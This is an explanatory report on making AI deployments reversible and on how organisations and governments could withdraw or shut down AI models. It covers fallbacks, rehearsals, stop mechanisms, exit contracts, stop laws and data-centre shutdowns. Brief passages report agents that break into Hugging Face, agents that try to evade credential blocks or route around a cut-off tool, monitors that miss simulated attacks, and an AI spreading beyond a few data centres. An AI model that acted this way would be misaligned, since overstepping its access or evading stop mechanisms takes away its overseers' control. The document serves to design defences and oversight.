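Agents could do much of the technical work when an organisation has to replace one AI model with another. They could search its software for calls to the old model, rewrite the prompts and test them on past cases with known answers. This might have helped the Pentagon rebuild its workflows faster, but the new model would still have needed security approval, and analysts would still have had to learn its weaknesses.

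Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, even though that system serves as their specification. An agent could have found the step that the Finnish accountants overlooked, because it was in the old program's code, but it would have more trouble finding a behaviour of an AI model that nobody had written down.

An order against all AI would take away the agents as well. When Gergely met Sumner, export controls had made Fable, the model that rewrote Bun, unavailable. The rewrite was already complete, but a company halfway through a similar project would have had to switch models or wait. Under a general ban, it could not have switched.

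A government could give organisations a notice period in which to have AI agents write ordinary software for the jobs AI had been doing. This might work well for tasks with fixed rules, such as calculating depreciation. It would work badly for tasks such as summarising interviews or answering unusual complaints, which people often give to language models because nobody can write adequate rules for them. After the notice period, human programmers would also have to maintain hundreds of thousands of lines of code that none of them had read.

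### The four scopes of removal

Removing one hosted model is the easiest case. The provider can switch it off in hours, and users can move to another model and have agents help with retesting. If the model has open weights, how long removal takes depends on how many copies exist and how many of their holders obey the order.

The Pentagon's seven months is the nearest guide for a ban on one vendor, at least for a large, cautious organisation that can buy from competitors. Agents might speed up the rewriting, leaving approvals and the search for hidden uses as the slower steps. A wider ban would send many customers to the remaining vendors at the same time. Those vendors might not have enough computing capacity, just as suppliers and tower crews could not serve all of America's carriers at once.

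If a ban covers only one kind of use, AI can still help with the migration but cannot do the job itself. Agents could write conventional software and prepare training material, but people would have to do whatever the software could not. The recovery time would depend on how much skill they had kept. The accounting team needed about two years to recover a fairly narrow skill.

No case in the table resembles removing AI in general. Organisations would have no rival model to buy and no AI agent to help with the move, so the Pentagon's seven months is a poor guide to how long removal would take. The accountants' two years is a better starting point, though a profession that had stopped training beginners would need longer.

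## How to keep an AI deployment reversible

America's rural phone companies and the Pentagon did most of their preparation after they were ordered to remove a technology. An organisation can do much of that work when it adopts an AI system, before anyone relies on it. A deployment is reversible if the organisation can withdraw the system within a stated time and at a bearable cost, and has shown this in a test.

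Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes a framework for banks and other financial firms. It extends to AI the plans that British financial firms must already have for keeping important services running through a severe disruption. Most AI rules concern whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, but a model could pass every such check and still be impossible to do without. Shelby applies the framework only to invented examples and reports no trial in a real firm.

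### Registering and ranking each use

The firm starts a register by listing the services its customers rely on, and then every AI component each service needs, including models inside software it has bought. Arranging the register by service rather than by supplier shows which services would stop if a component were switched off. An AI bill of materials helps identify models hidden inside products. Teams can also easily add models to their work without telling whoever keeps the register, so the firm could refuse to issue passwords for a model until someone has registered the use.

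It then ranks each use by how much harm stopping it would cause and how easily the service could continue. Shelby calls a use substitutable if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if people or fixed rules could keep a reduced service going, and irreducible if it has no workable fallback.

| Tier | Harm if it stops | Ways to carry on | What the firm should do |
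|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to build an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model, people or fixed rules | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure important services don't start to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

Ranking AI uses one at a time can hide a larger dependency. A single provider might supply a bank's customer-service assistant, several office tools and the program that checks new customers' documents. The bank could manage without any one of them, but if it lost the provider, it would lose them all on the same day, so Shelby recommends ranking providers as well. Competitors may depend on the same provider too, but only a regulator could find out how many do.

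The firm also has to decide when a model counts as having failed. Suppose a lender starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time, so no outage alarm goes off, but the scores become less and less accurate. Shelby therefore wants firms to set an error limit in advance, test the model regularly on cases with known answers, and switch to the fallback when errors exceed the limit. Shelby concedes that this is harder with a hosted model, because the provider may change it without notice.

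### A fallback that someone can run

People can take over from a failed AI system only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work unaided, and they practise. Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model and then scraps the rules. That leaves the bank without a fallback, even if its register lists one.

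Another of the invented firms uses a chatbot to answer customers and keeps a contact centre that could handle the calls if the chatbot failed. This works until managers cut the contact centre to save money. They will always be tempted to cut it, because those savings may have been the reason for buying the chatbot.

A proposal called safe fallback would use an older, weaker AI model as the stand-in. Suppose a company uses a provider's newest model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider hears credible reports that copies of the model are helping to launch one. The provider would send the company's requests to the previous model, adjusting the prompts to suit it. The company would put human experts on call to check the weaker model's work until the provider fixed the fault. Both would have planned and tested the switch beforehand. Regulators would require such arrangements for important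 services, much as they require hospitals to have backup power.

An older model may share the newer one's fault, especially if the same company made both. If Anthropic's tests after the June order were right, switching Fable's customers to Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model would have kept them working without removing the danger. An order against the whole company, like the Pentagon's, would have taken away both models. A rival's model is less exposed to these risks, though it may run in the same data centres. For its most critical services, a firm needs at least one fallback that uses no AI.

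### An invented bank loses its fraud model

Suppose a bank's AI screens 10,000 fraud alerts a day. It closes the obvious false alarms and passes about 2,000 alerts to a team of 40 people, who can each clear 60 a day. If the AI stops, the team can clear only 2,400 of the 10,000, so the backlog grows by 7,600 a day. After five days, 38,000 alerts are waiting, and much of the stolen money probably can't be recovered.

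Suppose also that 200 of each day's alerts are real frauds, and that staff recognise every fraud they examine. If they take alerts in order of arrival, they will examine 24 per cent of them and catch about 48 frauds. The bank has three ways to do better:

- **Stricter ranking.** Fixed rules put the riskiest alerts first, such as large payments to new recipients. If the top 2,400 contain 70 per cent of the frauds, staff catch 140.
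- **An older model.** It closes 7,000 alerts, including 10 real frauds by mistake, and passes on 3,000. Staff can examine four-fifths of those and catch about 152 frauds. Ten more people could clear the other 600 and bring the total to 190.
- **More staff.** Clearing every alert by hand takes 167 people, or 127 more than the bank has.

| Response | Extra staff | Alerts left over each day | Frauds caught, out of 200 |
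|---|---|---|---|
| Existing staff, in order of arrival | 0 | 7,600 | 48 |
| Stricter ranking | 0 | 7,600 | 140 |
| Older model | 0 | 600 | 152 |
| Older model and more staff | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Staff only | 127 | 0 | 200 |

With these numbers, stricter ranking does nearly as well as the older model unless the bank can also find ten more people. The bank could also keep using stricter ranking after an order against the provider, or against AI in general. It should therefore keep its ranking rules up to date even if it expects to use the older model first.

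The cost of redundancy depends on the kind. Ten extra employees at £50,000 each would cost £500,000 a year. During a stoppage, they would catch 38 more frauds a day than the older model and the existing team. If the average fraud is £1,000, that saves £38,000 a day, so the extra employees pay for themselves only if the main model is unavailable for more than 13 days a year.

The bank could instead train ten people from other departments and have each practise one day a month. That takes 120 working days a year, worth about £27,000, and avoiding a single day's stoppage would recover the cost. These people have other jobs, however, so they could fill the gap for a few weeks but probably not for a year.

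The bank could also hold payments until someone checks them. Under stricter ranking, holding the payments behind all 7,600 leftover alerts would stop the remaining 60 frauds but delay 7,540 genuine payments a day. Holding only the largest payments would annoy fewer customers. *The Law of Stop* recommends such compulsory delays for a few actions that are hard to undo, because switching off an AI agent cannot reverse a trade it has completed.

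### A replaceable interface

If 50 of the bank's programs each call a provider's model directly, changing providers means altering all 50. The bank can avoid this by sending every request through its own gateway. Each program writes its request in the bank's format, and the gateway translates it for whichever model is in use. The gateway can also check the model's answers. For example, if a new model writes dates in a different order, the gateway can catch the change before another program misreads them.

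A gateway makes it easy to connect a new model but doesn't ensure that its outputs will match the old model's. The bank still needs past cases with known answers for each use, so that it can test a replacement quickly. It also has to give up some features that only one provider offers. Since every request passes through the gateway, the gateway needs a backup too.

Agents are harder to stop than models that only answer questions. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone could halt one:

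- the model
- the agent's connections to tools and other services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips in those servers
- the electricity supply

Stopping an agent in one place may not be enough. If the provider stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the bank cuts off one tool, the agent may find another way to do the task. The bank therefore has to withdraw the agent's passwords, cancel any queued tasks and check what the agent has already sent or paid. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

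Attackers can also exploit a stop mechanism. A thief who could send a false command might switch off a bank's fraud screening just before a robbery. *The Law of Stop* recommends that the system check who sent a command and whether that person has authority for that particular stop. The agent should not be able to decide whether the command is valid or to disable the mechanism. The bank might let any member of its security team pause a single agent but require two people to shut down all of its fraud screening.

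### Staff and exit terms

The bank's 40 staff need practice on alerts the AI has not screened. Otherwise they see only the fifth that the AI marks as suspicious, and may forget what an ordinary alert looks like. Half a day a month on a random sample of unscreened alerts would help, and recruits could start with this work. The bank would also find out how often the AI closes a real fraud by mistake.

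The contract with the provider should allow the bank to leave and give it time to do so. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required this of financial firms since January 2025, for AI as well as other computer services. The act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) also requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for such services. Before signing one that supports a critical function, a firm must consider how easily it could replace the provider and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

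For critical functions, firms must also have documented exit plans that they test and review. The contract must require the provider to keep the service running for a set transition period while the firm moves to a competitor or brings the work in-house. It must also set out how the firm will get its data back if the provider goes bankrupt or the contract ends.

Some banks do not yet fully comply. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, said in March that some were behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption (ECB, 2026). It intended to inspect them on site to check their progress.

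A transition period is useful in a price dispute, a bankruptcy or a planned removal. It would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, because a provider cannot promise to keep running a model that the government has ordered it to withdraw. Small organisations may also lack the bargaining power to get good terms. To address this, DORA requires both sides to consider standard clauses written by public authorities, and a clinic buying AI software could use similar clauses.

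### Rehearsing the loss

The only way to find out whether a fallback works is to use it. The bank could begin by sending 500 alerts to the fallback one morning while the AI screens the same alerts as usual, so that no customer is at risk. Next, it could run the whole service on the fallback for a day, with the AI ready to resume. In a harder rehearsal, it would assume that every model from the provider, including the older one, was unavailable. Each time, the bank would record how long the switch took, how many frauds the staff missed and which programs failed that were not on the register.

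A one-day rehearsal won't reveal a growing backlog or exhausted staff. It may also miss work that the bank does only once a year, or a gap like the Finnish accountants' missing step, which nobody noticed for months. The bank should therefore also rehearse at the end of the financial year and at other unusual times.

Rehearsals also teach people that they are allowed to stop a system. *The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator and began to choke him. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. An employee who thinks an expensive AI system may be making mistakes has more reason to hesitate than those passengers did, because stopping it unnecessarily could be embarrassing and costly.

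A company can make stopping the default. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule works only if the monitor detects the problem. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, it caught eight of the attacks in all ten tests and missed 20 in all ten. Human reports and checks on results therefore need to be able to trigger a pause too.

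Being able to withdraw a model easily might encourage people to take more risks. A manager who believes the bank could withdraw a model by the evening may approve it after less testing, though nobody knows how strong this temptation would be. Withdrawal prevents further harm, but it doesn't return stolen money or compensate a customer whose account the bank wrongly froze. Regulators could reduce the temptation by letting organisations keep an important system only if they have successfully rehearsed withdrawing it, and by never accepting that rehearsal as a substitute for testing the system before use. An organisation with no way to withdraw a model may keep using one it knows is harmful.

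### Who may order a stop

An organisation can prepare to lose a system, but only a government can compel others to give it up. *The Law of Stop* examines forty AI laws, standards and company policies and finds binding requirements to stop, or be able to stop, an AI system or service in only seven. These are the main powers and duties, with an American bill for comparison:

| Place | Who may act | Trigger | Status |
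|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam | State agencies; developers and providers must also act themselves | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| China | Regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | In force |
| European Union | Organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it | They have reason to think it presents a risk | Enacted, but mostly postponed to December 2027 |
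| United States | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | A bill introduced in July 2026 |

Under Korea's broad but vague law, any agency head may request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, but no particular agency is responsible for preparing for one. The EU will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar for the people who oversee them, but no public authority has the power to press it.

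The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. Homeland Security would also consider requiring them to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version, which is close to the safe fallback proposal. American officials had no such law in June and used export controls instead. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before a shutdown.

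*The Law of Stop* also examines past incidents for what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system. Two language models classified 1,213 reports, about 80 per cent of which involved no stop. In 632 cases a stop would have been possible, but someone lacked either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technical means. For agents and other autonomous systems, by contrast, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases.

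Two things weaken these figures. The study's rules counted deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem, which raised the number of cases attributed to missing authority. Also, most of the autonomous systems that had no technical means of being stopped were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. Still, the results suggest that new legal powers would do little about agents unless someone had also built a way to stop them.

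A general power to stop AI would give officials more ways to punish a critic, as Judge Lin found they had done to Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* proposes that an emergency order should name the activity it covers, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short time unless officials show that it is still necessary. It should also state the conditions for restarting the system. The American bill would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but its orders would have no expiry date. They would also stay in force while the company appealed, which is sensible in a real emergency but harmful if the order was a mistake.

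No law in the survey requires hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. *The Law of Stop* proposes such a duty, with a separate minimum for each industry. Hospitals would have to be able to assess urgent patients, banks to authorise payments, and utilities to keep water flowing. The regulator would also need a plan for working without the systems it might order others to switch off.

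### Market access and official guidance

The European Union already has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

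Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. The talks could give customers time to prepare if the Commission told them early enough. The article itself contains no duty to warn customers or help them replace the model.

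Official guidance on retiring AI is mostly voluntary. *AI RMF Core* (2023), which the American standards agency NIST is revising, advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, have procedures for phasing them out safely, and make contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from other companies. The accompanying playbook, which myctrl.tools reproduces, suggests backup systems and standard procedures that minimise disruption.

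*Decommission*, part of an Australian government technical standard, covers retiring the whole working system, not only the model. This is useful advice because an organisation that deletes a model may leave behind its passwords, stored data and the programs that call it. But neither document specifies how quickly an organisation must be able to manage without the system.

### A fund for removal

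Small organisations may be unable to pay for a removal that the public wants. A government could set up a fund to help them before it is needed, using the earlier removals as a guide. The fund described below is a proposal, since none of the laws and bills above includes one.

The fund would pay the extra cost of moving to a substitute, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does. If money ran short, it would pay in full for the most critical users first, instead of giving everyone an equal share as America's telecom programme initially did. The fund could also offer a fixed sum for each type of use instead of refunding receipts. A clinic that received £40,000 and switched for £30,000 would keep the difference, so it would have a reason to look for cheaper methods. Clinics with unusual equipment would need a way to ask for more.

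Such a fund could encourage reckless adoption, since users would expect someone else to pay for removing the AI. Unlike the telecom programme, an AI fund could refuse to cover any use that began after an official warning. It could also reward preparation by paying only for registered uses that have a rehearsed fallback. A levy on AI providers would make the companies that profit from the dependence pay part of the cost, though they would probably pass some of it on to customers.

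### Shutting down data centres

A government might need to stop a model whose provider had lost control of it or would not cooperate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what an emergency shutdown would involve. Authorities would have to find the machines running the AI, perhaps through its internet address, and stop it from spreading, partly by making cloud companies and online banks verify their customers' identities. Then they could shut down the data centres.

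If the AI stayed inside a few data centres, shutting it down would be fairly straightforward. If it had spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could stop it. They suggest researching last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also disable hospitals, telephones and the equipment people would need to manage without AI, so the shutdown itself could be disastrous.

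These measures are all proposals, and *The Law of Stop* finds no AI law in force that covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips inside them or their power supply. Barnett and colleagues think governments already have the technology to inspect data centres and restrict what happens there, but that controls built into the chips are far less ready. Under one design, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, a chip would stop working unless someone regularly renewed its licence. An AI running on such chips would stop when the licences lapsed, even if nobody had managed to send a stop command. But anyone who controlled the licensing system, or broke into it, could disable a large part of the economy by withholding renewals.

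A data centre may run a dangerous model alongside a hospital's records and a payment system. Before cutting the centre's power, officials would need to know which essential services it supports and whether they can move elsewhere. A sudden power cut may also destroy logs that investigators need. If there is time, it would be better to isolate the model's servers first, then move essential services to their fallbacks and copy the logs before shutting down the rest.

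Barnett and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers for systems in which one failure can cause others, such as power grids, supply chains and stock markets. Many stock exchanges already halt trading automatically after a sharp fall in prices. A similar pause in other systems could limit the damage from a faulty AI, or from the sudden loss of one that many companies use.
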